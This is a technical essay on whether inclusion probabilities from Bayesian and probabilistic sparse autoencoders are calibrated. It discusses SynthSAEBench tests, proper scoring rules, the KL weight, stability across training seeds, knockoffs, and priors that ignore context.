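Adding a KL term to a Binary Concrete gate doesn't fully solve the problem either. Maddison and colleagues warn that combining smooth gates with the KL divergence for discrete switches gives a loss that is not necessarily a bound on the model's log-likelihood. In the running example, this combination at a temperature of 1 gives a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.36, because half-open gates can fit the activation in ways a switch can't. They recommend using the smooth distribution for both the prior and the approximate posterior. This gives a valid bound, but for a model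 whose latents are smooth gates, which approach switches as the temperature falls.

*Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (Rolfe, 2016) keeps truly binary switches inside the model. Each switch has a smooth companion variable that is exactly zero when the switch is off and between 0 and 1 when it is on. The decoder receives only the companion, which lets gradients through, while the KL term applies to the switches. A stated probability of 0.5 therefore means that the companion is non-zero half the time, without the hard-concrete gate's offset.

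Rolfe also drops the assumption that the switches are independent given the input. His encoder samples the switches in groups, and each group's probabilities depend on the values drawn for the groups before it. For the two atoms, it could match the exact posterior by turning the first latent on with probability 0.45, then the second with probability 0.83 if the first is off and 0.0006 if it is on. Averaging over the first latent gives the second its correct inclusion probability of 0.45. An SAE with thousands of latents would need many groups to capture every overlap, and each group adds a step to the encoder.

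### What Li and colleagues report

Li and colleagues tested Probabilistic TopK on GPT-2 and the more recent Qwen3 models. They report in their abstract that, when few latents are active, it consistently achieves a better trade-off between sparsity and code quality than the baselines (a Pareto improvement), and that more latents stay alive. The second result is what one would expect if random gates let idle latents into training, but neither result measures whether the probabilities are calibrated.

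According to the abstract, coefficient magnitudes are "more correlated with the confidence of feature presence". Feature presence is the right event for interpretability, but a coefficient that combines a gate with a size mixes confidence with strength. A coefficient of 0.36 could come from a latent that is probably off (gate probability 0.36, size 1) or from one that is probably on but faint (gate probability 0.9, size 0.4). A user would need both the gate probability and the size to tell these cases apart.

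Correlation is also weaker than calibration, because doubling every probability would not change the correlation. The abstract describes no comparison with independently known features, so calibration remains a design aim for Probabilistic TopK.

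## Testing calibration on synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows for certain when a feature is present in a language model, so a calibration test has to start with artificial activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a generator that records which features went into each activation. They built it to compare SAE architectures and report no calibration measure, but a calibration test needs these records.

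### How the generator builds an activation

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, each a random direction of length 1. A feature's overlap with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. For each activation, the generator works in four steps:

1. It draws a normal variable for every feature, with some correlation between features, and switches on those whose variable exceeds a threshold. The thresholds give firing rates that follow a Zipf distribution, a power law like that of word frequencies, from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.
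2. It gives each active feature a magnitude, which averages 5 for the most common feature and 4 for the rarest.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 features arranged in 128 trees. A child such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent "dog" is, and its magnitude scales with the parent's. Siblings such as "dog" and "bird" are never active together.
4. It multiplies each active direction by its magnitude and adds them up, along with a fixed offset.

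An average activation has 34 active features, or 0.2% of the total.

None of these steps adds noise. If the feature directions are known, an activation with 34 active features almost surely determines which features are active, so the exact posterior probability that each feature is active is 0 or 1. Any probability in between reflects limited computation or a wrong model. Testing uncertainty that comes from noisy data would require adding noise of known variance to the activations.

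A model with limited computation would still have plenty of uncertainty about which features are active. The average activation has length 28, so its projection on a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1 (28/√768). Suppose a model used only the projection on a feature's own direction and treated interference from other features as normal noise. A feature with rate 0.4 and magnitude 5 would probably be present if the projection were above 2.6. For a feature with rate 0.0005 and magnitude 4, the threshold would be 3.9, and nearly half of the feature's occurrences would fall below it. Good calibration on common features is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on rare ones.

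### Matching latents to features

To score a latent, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first match it to the feature whose direction is most similar to its atom, ignoring sign. They then count the latent as detecting that feature whenever its value is above zero. Precision is the share of these detections that are correct, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is a separate measure that averages the similarity of directions across one-to-one pairs of latents and features.

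They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they expect SAEs on real language models to have fewer latents than features too. The Matryoshka SAE, in which nested parts of the dictionary each learn to reconstruct the activation alone, had the best F1, about 0.88. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, had the best reconstructions but poor F1. As superposition increased, these SAEs explained more of the variance while their F1 fell, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the right latents are active.

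Logistic regression probes trained on the true labels reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information for a linear classifier to do much better than the SAEs.

Vafaii and colleagues used the generator to test BeFOND, their on-off model, which refines its inclusion probabilities over repeated steps on each input. The mean-field baseline also fits on-off latents iteratively but learns its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser. They gave every model 16,384 latents, one per feature, and matched latents to features one to one. The table shows averages over three training runs.

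| Model | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.8980 | 0.9702 | 0.9519 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.7844 | 0.8478 | 0.7257 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 0.8132 | 0.7828 | 0.8240 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.6510 | 0.6410 | 0.5238 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.5829 | 0.5464 | 0.4050 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.5358 | 0.4454 | 0.2984 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.4826 | 0.3263 | 0.1865 |

BeFOND clearly detects features best here, but the size of its lead depends on how well the baselines are trained. With changes that included measures against dead latents, JumpReLU's F1 and Matryoshka's F1 on rare features both rose to 0.85, each in a single run. Vafaii and colleagues also stopped parent features from scaling the magnitudes of their children. This makes active features more uniform in size, which should suit a model whose latents have a fixed size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that more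 variable magnitudes lowered F1 for every SAE they tested.

### Why F1 doesn't measure calibration

F1 depends only on whether each feature is classified as on or off. BeFOND's cutoff is 0.5, so changing every probability above 0.5 to 0.99 would leave F1 the same, whether or not the original probabilities were calibrated.

A high F1 limits how often a detector can be wrong when it marks a feature as active. If its F1 is F, its precision is at least F/(2 − F). BeFOND's precision therefore averages at least 0.94 over all features and 0.91 over the rarest quarter. This is reassuring where BeFOND gives probabilities close to 1, but it doesn't show whether features given a probability of 0.6 are active 60% of the time.

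F1 also depends on how common the feature is. A detector that catches 90% of occurrences and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of other inputs has an F1 of 0.95 for a feature present in 40% of inputs, but only 0.46 for one present in 0.05%. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, correct for this with a "calibrated F1", which reweights false alarms as if every label were equally common. With their reference rate of 0.1%, the detector would score 0.62 for both features. This makes detection scores comparable across features but doesn't test whether probabilities are calibrated.

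The logistic probes detect features almost perfectly, but their probabilities may be far too high. Their AUC, the chance that a random input with the feature scores above a random input without it, averages 0.9999. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them with a loss that corrects for class imbalance. If this correction gives the present and absent cases equal total weight, it adds log((1 − p)/p) to the log-odds of a feature with rate p, or 7.6 at a rate of 0.0005. A true probability of 0.01 would then become 0.95. This shift doesn't change the AUC, and because each probe has its own tuned threshold, it doesn't hurt F1 either.

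### A step-by-step calibration test

The generator's records make a direct test possible:

1. **Define presence.** Count a feature as present only if it contributes to the activation, since the hierarchy can remove a feature after its switch has come on.
2. **Match latents to features.** Pair them one to one by the similarity of their directions, without looking at when they are active. Leave out pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8, the cutoff Vafaii and colleagues use to decide whether a dictionary covers a feature, and report how many are missing.
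3. **Collect probabilities on new inputs.** For BeFOND, use the inclusion probability. For an SAE with random gates or added noise, use the share of passes in which the latent is on. Treat a hard code as a forecast of 0 or 1.
4. **Plot a reliability curve for each frequency band.** If the 4,096 rarest features all fired at the minimum rate, they would supply only 2 of the 34 active features on an average input, so a pooled curve would mostly describe common features. Bins evenly spaced in log-odds avoid putting nearly every case in the lowest bin.
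5. **Show how many cases each bin contains.** With 100 independent cases at a true probability of 0.8, the observed frequency would usually fall anywhere between 0.72 and 0.88.
6. **Report a proper score and a measure of sharpness.** A proper score is one that a forecaster optimises, on average, by giving the true probability. The Brier score is proper, and so is the log loss, which is minus the log of the probability given to what actually happened.

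Matching errors can look like calibration errors. Suppose a latent responds equally to two equally common features that never occur together, and its probability is 1 whenever either is present. If the latent is matched to one of them, that feature is present in only half the cases where the probability is 1. This error comes from the latent's learned atom rather than from inferring when that atom is in use. Repeating the test with the true dictionary would show how much of the error comes from inference alone.

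Measuring calibration on rare features also requires a lot of data. A million inputs contain about 400,000 occurrences of the most common feature but only about 500 of the rarest, spread over all the bins. Pooling rare features gives smoother curves but can hide errors in individual latents. Ten million inputs would give about 5,000 occurrences of each of the rarest features, enough to examine them individually.

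### The base-rate trap

A feature present on 0.05% of inputs occurs about 500 times in a million inputs. A forecast of 0.0005 on every input is perfectly calibrated for this feature but finds none of those occurrences, as with the earlier feature present on 1% of inputs.

The table compares it with three forecasts from a useful detector, which flags 500 inputs and is right about 400 of them. The other 999,500 inputs contain the remaining 100 occurrences. The calibrated forecast gives a probability of 0.8 to the flagged inputs and 0.0001 to the rest. The overconfident forecast gives 0.99 to the flagged inputs, and the hard code gives 1 to the flagged inputs and 0 to the rest. Squared error and log loss are totals over the million inputs.

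| Forecast | ECE | Squared error | Log loss (nats) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.0005 | 0 | 500 | 4,300 | 0 |
| Calibrated detector | 0 | 180 | 1,271 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident detector | 0.0001 | 198 | 1,485 | 0.80 |
| Hard code | 0.0002 | 200 | Infinite | 0.80 |

The useless forecast ties for first on ECE, ahead of two detectors that find most of the occurrences. F1 identifies the useless forecast but doesn't distinguish between the three detectors. The calibrated detector ranks first on both proper scores. Squared error is nearly the same for the overconfident detector and the hard code, but log loss is infinite for the hard code because that code assigns zero probability to 100 actual occurrences.

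The calibrated detector beats the constant forecast because its probabilities are sharper. Their squared deviations from the average of 0.0005 add up to 320, which is exactly how much the detector lowers the squared error. The same sum is 490 for the overconfident detector, but its error is higher because the extra sharpness is unjustified.

### How the KL weight changes the answer

Calibration also depends on a setting that researchers often tune for other reasons. In the earlier example with one on-off latent, the evidence in favour of "on" was 4. A KL weight β divides this evidence, so

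log-odds of "on" = −4.595 + 4/β.

| KL weight | Stated probability | Actual frequency | Noise variance that would give the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

With the dictionary, prior and noise fixed, a KL weight of β and a noise variance of σ² give the same posterior as a weight of 1 and a variance of βσ². A weight other than 1 can therefore correct for a wrong noise variance. If a model assumed a variance of 0.05 when the true value was 0.1, a weight of 2 would restore calibration. The equivalence does not hold if the model also learns the noise variance, because the weight then affects the learned value.

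A weight that produces good features doesn't necessarily produce good probabilities. Vafaii and colleagues used weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on versions of the benchmark with 512, 384 and 256 dimensions, and 1.6 for the scores in the table of models above. They also used a rolling prior, in which each inference step takes the previous step's probabilities as its prior and counts the same activation as evidence again. They point out that this isn't ordinary conditioning on one observation.

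For an isolated latent, 200 such steps with a weight of 1.6 multiply the evidence by 200/1.6, or 125. In the running example, a projection of 0.51 gives evidence of only 0.1 and an exact probability of 0.011. The rolling prior would raise that probability to 0.9996, almost the same as the 1 that a hard threshold at 0.5 would give. Near-certainty can be justified on the benchmark's noise-free activations, and BeFOND's high F1 suggests that it usually is. With noise of variance 0.1, the rolling prior's probability would be badly overconfident.

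### What recalibration can repair

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct miscalibrated classifiers, divides every log-odds value by a single temperature chosen to minimise the log loss on labelled data. A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5, which helps when a classifier is too confident in both directions.

It can't undo a KL weight of 0.5 in the example. The stated probability is 0.97 and the correct one is 0.36, but dividing positive log-odds by any temperature leaves them positive, so the probability never falls below 0.5. The exact correction for this latent is

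correct log-odds = β × (stated log-odds) + (1 − β) × (prior log-odds).

With β = 0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 × 3.405 + 0.5 × (−4.595) = −0.595, which is a probability of 0.36. The correction needs a shift as well as a scale, and the shift depends on the feature's firing rate. Prior log-odds on the benchmark range from −0.4 for the most common feature to −7.6 for the rarest, so a single correction for the whole dictionary would leave errors for both very common and very rare features. Fitting a separate scale and shift in each frequency band, a form of Platt scaling, would remove most of these errors. The logistic probes need only the shift if their loss gave active and inactive examples equal total weight. In that case, subtracting 7.6 from the log-odds would restore the rarest feature's probabilities.

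Recalibration can't recover information missing from the stated probabilities. In the earlier two-atom example, the factorised posterior gave probabilities of 0.82 and 0.003 to two features that were equally likely. Many clearly absent features also have a probability of 0.003, so a recalibration curve has to map them and the second feature to the same value.

Fitting the curve also requires labels, which for most features exist only in synthetic data. A curve from SynthSAEBench would apply to a language model only if the features in both had similar firing rates, magnitudes and overlaps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set the number of features, correlations, hierarchy or superposition to match a real model.

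### Simulation-based calibration

A model with a stated prior and noise level can generate its own test data. Simulation-based calibration draws a code from the prior, turns the code into an activation using the model's dictionary and noise, and runs inference on that activation. It repeats this many times and compares the inferred probabilities with the true codes. If inference is exact, latents given a probability of 0.36 will have been on about 36% of the time. For continuous magnitudes, the method takes several draws from each posterior and ranks the true magnitude among them. Over many simulations, every rank should be equally common.

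Synthetic data can expose errors in inference without labels from the real network. In the running example, simulations would show that a KL weight of 0.5 makes the stated probability too high. They could also reveal an overconfident factorised posterior or a trained encoder's amortisation gap.

Vafaii and colleagues compared approximate and exact probabilities in a model with two latents, rain and a sprinkler, either of which can make a lawn wet. They used a fixed prior and a KL weight of 1. When the roof gave no evidence about rain, both causes had an exact probability of 0.292, but BeFOND's factorised posterior gave each 0.229. When the roof was wet, the exact probability of rain was 0.961 and BeFOND gave 0.974. The approximation here was too low in the ambiguous case and slightly too high in the clear one, so an average error could hide both.

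A method that ignores the activation and always returns the prior will pass simulation-based calibration, because the simulated latents are active at exactly the prior rate. This is a version of the base-rate trap, and as with the benchmark, detecting it requires a proper scoring rule.

The test also can't show that the model is wrong. Suppose a feature occurs on 0.1% of inputs but the model's prior is 1%. At the same projection of 0.9, the correct probability is 0.05, but exact inference under the model gives 0.36. The simulations use the same mistaken prior, so 0.36 would look calibrated even though it is seven times too high.

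An on-off model like BeFOND assumes Gaussian noise and independent features of fixed size, whereas the SynthSAEBench generator has no noise and uses correlated features of varying size, with a hierarchy among them. Testing the model first on data simulated from its own assumptions and then on the benchmark, with the true feature directions supplied in both cases, would show how much its calibration worsens when those assumptions are false.

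## Uncertainty about the dictionary and the prior

For real activations, the true feature directions and the true prior are unknown. Training produces one dictionary, the researcher chooses one prior, and every inclusion probability is computed as if both were correct. A Bayesian SAE can therefore give a latent a 0.95 probability of being active on some input even though an SAE trained from different starting weights would not contain that latent.

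### Averaging over dictionaries

Bayes' rule deals with an unknown dictionary D by averaging over it:

P(feature present | x, data) = ∫ P(feature present | x, D) p(D | data) dD.

The integrand is the inclusion probability under one dictionary times the probability of that dictionary given the training data. A practical substitute for the integral is to train M SAEs from different random seeds and average their inclusion probabilities, (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M)/M.

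This average makes sense only if every r refers to the same feature. An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so latent 17 might track French text in one run and percent signs in the next. Researchers therefore have to match latents across runs before averaging, usually by the cosine similarity of their atoms.

Some latents have no match in some runs. Suppose a latent appears in three of ten runs, each of which gives it a probability of 0.95 on some input. The average is 0.285 if the other seven runs count as zero and 0.95 if they are excluded. Neither figure is clearly right, because a run without this latent may represent the same feature with several other atoms.

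Separating code uncertainty from dictionary uncertainty is more informative. Code uncertainty is about which latents are on, given the dictionary, and dictionary uncertainty is about which latents the dictionary contains. With missing latents counted as zero, the on-off outcome in this example has a variance of 0.204. Code uncertainty, the within-run variance r(1 − r) averaged over the runs, accounts for 0.014 of that, and differences between runs account for the other 0.190. If all ten runs had given 0.285, the average would be the same, but all the uncertainty would be about the code.

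An average over seeds also differs slightly from the Bayesian average. If one dictionary fits better than another by 0.001 nats per activation, then over a billion independent activations it becomes e^1,000,000 times as probable. The true posterior would therefore be extremely narrow. Runs differ mostly because training ends in different local optima. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the same explanation. Averaging over seeds measures how much a result depends on the starting weights.

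### How often latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the atoms. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

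Two later studies used a simpler rule, counting a latent as reappearing in another run if any atom in that run has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own atom. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated each latent's probability of reappearing. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels.

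| Study | Interpreted model | Latents | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% in a second run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% in a second run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, k = 64 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of the other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, k = 64 | 8,192 | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, k = 256 | 8,192 | 3% in both other runs |

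The shares aren't directly comparable, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ. One-to-one pairing probably explains little of the gap, since Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches with or without it. Requiring encoder directions to agree too may matter more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a count based on atoms alone and a stricter count that includes the encoder.

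Even after nine runs, about 35% of the latents in one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The latent matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. The problem also affects networks trained to solve physics equations, for which *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a mean similarity of about 0.35 between matched atoms.

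Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with more latents or a higher k, and rose with longer training. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that reappeared in at most 5% of runs levelled off at about 8%. In ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and about 62 active latents, only 0.3% of latents were this unstable, compared with 9.8% in TopK SAEs with k = 64. However, the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89%).

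An SAE can reconstruct activations well before its dictionary has settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, training on 50 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality, but only 29% of latents passed the strict test for being shared with the 500-million-token SAE. With 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% passed the test. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that those runs started from the same weights, so SAEs trained from independent seeds might share even fewer latents.

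Where latents do match, averaging their probabilities seems reasonable. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. They also used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would reappear, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close an atom was to its ten nearest neighbours. Atoms in crowded regions reappeared more often, though Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

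The classifier could estimate dictionary uncertainty with little compute, but its outputs aren't calibrated probabilities. Like the earlier logistic probes, it was trained with a correction for class imbalance. On average, labelled latents have a 76% chance of being stable, but a latent with that true chance would get a score of about 0.5. The labels also leave out latents that reappeared in some runs but not others, which are the most uncertain ones.

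### Real features can vanish and wrong ones can persist

A latent that rarely reappears across training runs may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same lower-dimensional subspace, even though their individual directions differ. To test whether real features could produce this pattern, they built synthetic data in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because each SAE found the plane but learned different directions within it. In such a case, the probability that something in the plane is active should depend less on the seed than the probability that any one latent is active.

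Agreement across runs also doesn't prove that a latent is right, since every run minimises the same loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the best dictionary under an L1 penalty must satisfy, including that no latent is active only when another latent is active.

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "dog" and another for "golden retriever", which is active only when "dog" is. Tilting the "golden retriever" atom slightly towards "dog" allows a smaller "dog" activation whenever both are on. The reconstruction stays the same and the total penalty falls, so the original dictionary wasn't optimal. If both features have size 1 and orthogonal directions, the penalty is 2 with two latents and 1.41 with a single atom for their sum.

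Training therefore favours a "golden retriever" atom that already includes "dog", and a "dog" latent that stays off for golden retrievers. Every seed could learn this pair, in which case posterior inference would give "dog" a probability near zero on a text about a golden retriever, and averaging over seeds would not raise it.

### Ensembles of SAEs

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines SAEs in two ways. Naive bagging trains several SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions. Boosting trains them in sequence, each on the error left by the previous ones, and adds up their reconstructions.

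Neither method matches latents across runs and averages them. Averaging eight reconstructions is the same as joining the eight dictionaries into one and dividing every latent's value by eight. A feature found in all eight runs then has eight latents. Gadgil and colleagues suggest these copies explain why bagging did badly at removing gender information from a classifier, since switching off the 20 most relevant latents could leave other copies active.

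They compared ensembles of eight SAEs with a single large SAE that had the same total number of latents. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Method | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Single large SAE | 0.948 | 0.268 |
| Naive bagging | 0.974 | 0.633 |
| Boosting | 0.995 | 0.583 |

Boosting also had the best reconstruction on the other two language models, but bagging did worse than the large SAE there.

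The stability score is the cosine similarity between an atom and its closest match in any of four other runs, averaged over atoms. A bagged run has eight SAEs, so each atom is compared against 32 independently trained SAEs, rather than four for the large SAE. An atom that appears in only 10% of SAEs would have a match 97% of the time among 32 SAEs and 34% of the time among four. Bagging can therefore raise the score without making any individual SAE more reproducible.

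Neither Gadgil and colleagues nor the seed studies above test agreement across runs as a measure of confidence. Gerasimov and colleagues come closest. They show that latents which reappear often matter more for reconstruction and have better explanations, but their result concerns whole latents, not their activity on individual inputs. A direct test could train many SAEs on SynthSAEBench and check whether a feature is present 80% of the time when 80% of the runs mark it as active.

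Gerasimov and colleagues also used agreement between runs to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. This method reduces uncertainty about the dictionary, but it could discard real features that SAEs rarely isolate.

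### Knockoffs and false discoveries

When researchers search thousands of latents for those related to a task, some will correlate with the label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each latent with a fake copy of itself.

1. Create a fake copy of every latent that preserves its correlations with the other latents, without using the labels.
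2. Train a classifier on the real latents and the copies together.
3. For each latent, compute W, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its copy.
4. Select the latents whose W is at least some threshold t.

If a latent has no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide, it is interchangeable with its copy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless latents have W above t. The method uses the smallest t for which

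(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that are unrelated to the label, at or below q.

Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512 latents. The rule implies that at most 11 latents had a W at or below the negative of the threshold.

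This guarantee limits the average share of false positives over many repetitions to 10%. It is weaker than the paper's interpretation that at most 10% of the 129 are false positives, since any one set could contain more. The guarantee also requires copies with the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which almost never gives an exact zero, while SAE latents are often exactly zero, so the real false discovery rate could exceed 10%.

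The result also doesn't justify Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise. A latent that tracked French perfectly would fail this test if French had nothing to do with sentiment. Two identical latents would also both fail, however closely they tracked sentiment, because neither adds anything once the other is available. This makes the method a poor fit for bagged dictionaries, which contain many near-copies.

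A latent can also be associated with a task without being active on a given input. One selected latent was active on only 5% of the sentences and another on 74%. The knockoff method selects or rejects each latent once for the whole data set, and it assumes that the latent's recorded activity is correct. It could therefore select a latent that is often inactive when its feature is present, or often active when the feature is absent.

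| Measure | What it estimates | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion probability | Whether a latent is on for one input | Noise and overlapping atoms, with the dictionary and prior fixed |
| Reappearance probability | Whether another run would learn the latent | Starting weights |
| Knockoff selection | Whether a latent adds information about a label | The sample of labelled inputs and the random copies |

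### When the prior is wrong

Averaging over dictionaries doesn't correct a mistaken prior. In the earlier example with two overlapping atoms, both features had a prior of 0.05, and exact inference gave each a probability of 0.45. If the second feature's true prior is 0.005, the correct probabilities are 0.77 and 0.07. TopK's implied prior makes all latents equally common, so even exact inference under it would overestimate the probabilities of rare features that compete with common ones.

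A prior can also have the right rate for every feature but wrongly treat inputs as independent, which Lubana and colleagues criticise in *Priors in Time*. Suppose 1% of tokens are French, but a token after a French one is French 95% of the time. After any other token, the chance is only 0.05%. For the isolated latent with a projection of 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.1, exact inference gives these results:

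| Previous token | Probability with the correct prior | Probability with an independent prior |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Not French | 0.027 | 0.36 |

A reliability curve would not reveal this error. Across all tokens with this projection, 36% are French, so the independent prior is calibrated on average. But it is badly wrong within either group, so its Brier score is 0.229, compared with 0.018 for the prior that takes the previous token into account.

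Images have the same problem across space. Vision models divide an image into patches, and Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling the patches leaves an ordinary SAE's loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not penalize a "grass" latent for switching off in the middle of a lawn. If one patch of the lawn has a projection of 0.6 and the prior is 0.01, the posterior probability of grass is 0.03. If the surrounding grass raises the prior to 0.9, the posterior probability is 0.96.

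Mencattini and colleagues checked that real activations have this structure. In DINOv2, a vision model, a patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. Their Spatial-SAE splits each code into a part that neighbouring patches should share and a part for local detail, and penalises differences between neighbours in the shared part. It recovered known concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but the data were generated from the same two-part model that Spatial-SAE assumes, which gave it an advantage.

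The DINOv2 results are more independent evidence. The latents matched concepts better and covered whole regions, although the reconstructions lost some fine detail. Spatial-SAE estimates only the most probable code, so its results don't show whether the better prior would also give calibrated inclusion probabilities.

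## Whether the uncertainty says anything about the interpreted model

A posterior over codes needs a noise model as well as a dictionary and a prior. In an SAE's posterior, the "noise" is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It is not measurement error, like the error in an astronomer's reading of a star's brightness. Apart from rounding, the same text always produces the same activation in a language model, and the researcher records it exactly.

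In BeFOND, Vafaii and colleagues give each coordinate of the activation its own noise variance, and training moves this variance towards the expected squared reconstruction error in that coordinate. A better dictionary leaves less error, which lowers the noise variance and strengthens the evidence about every latent. A larger dictionary could therefore change the inclusion probabilities even if the network and the activation stayed the same.

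The SAE's training data matter too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller residual on such text than Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2. A Bayesian SAE trained on clinical text would therefore have a smaller noise term.

### Structure in the residual

The usual noise model assumes the error is Gaussian, independent of the code and has the same variance on every input. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the errors of 329 SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In most layers, a linear function of the activation predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. If the noise model were right and the SAE had found the correct codes, a linear function would predict none of it. Larger SAEs also made their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

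A linear map from the activation also predicted 15–72% of the error vector itself. This is weaker evidence against Gaussian noise, because noise is part of the activation. If noise made up 20% of the variance in every direction, a linear map would predict 20% of the noise. It would predict more if most of the signal lay in a few directions.

Noise that varies between tokens makes the probabilities wrong on individual inputs. Suppose the noise variance is 0.05 on easy tokens and 0.2 on hard ones, but the model assumes 0.1 everywhere. In the running example, the correct probability is 0.97 on easy tokens and 0.07 on hard ones, but the model gives 0.36 for both. Since the error's length is so predictable, letting the noise variance depend on the input might fix much of this.

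Better inference alone would not remove the residual. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best code, which lowered the unexplained variance by only 3–5%. The part of the error that a linear map couldn't predict barely changed, and in the middle layers it also stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew.

Some of the residual may be signal that sparsity discards and a noise model would count as noise. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse an activation with one stable direction and further variation spread evenly over many others, assuming a perfect dictionary and an L1 penalty. If the spread-out part has a total variance of 1 and the penalty weight is 0.2, their theorem implies that the code keeps at most 48% of that part when it covers 100 directions, 5% when it covers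 400 and 0.3% when it covers 900.

A high explained variance doesn't mean that the noise is negligible. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer, because a few activation values are enormous. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

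Squared error is also an unreliable guide to what the network uses. Engels and colleagues found that errors at one layer raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. But *ReSAE* (2026) reports SAEs that explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced activations at several layers. A Gaussian noise model scores codes by squared error alone, so it penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they affect the network's predictions.

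### Three readings of the probability

The noise level changes with the dictionary while the network stays the same, which is the best argument that the probability measures only the tool's misfit. However, the misfit isn't specific to one tool. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compared an SAE with a different kind of sparse dictionary on the same attention layers, and their errors tended to be large on the same tokens. The paper suggests a shared mismatch between sparse dictionaries and the network's representations, though very rare features could also explain the correlation.

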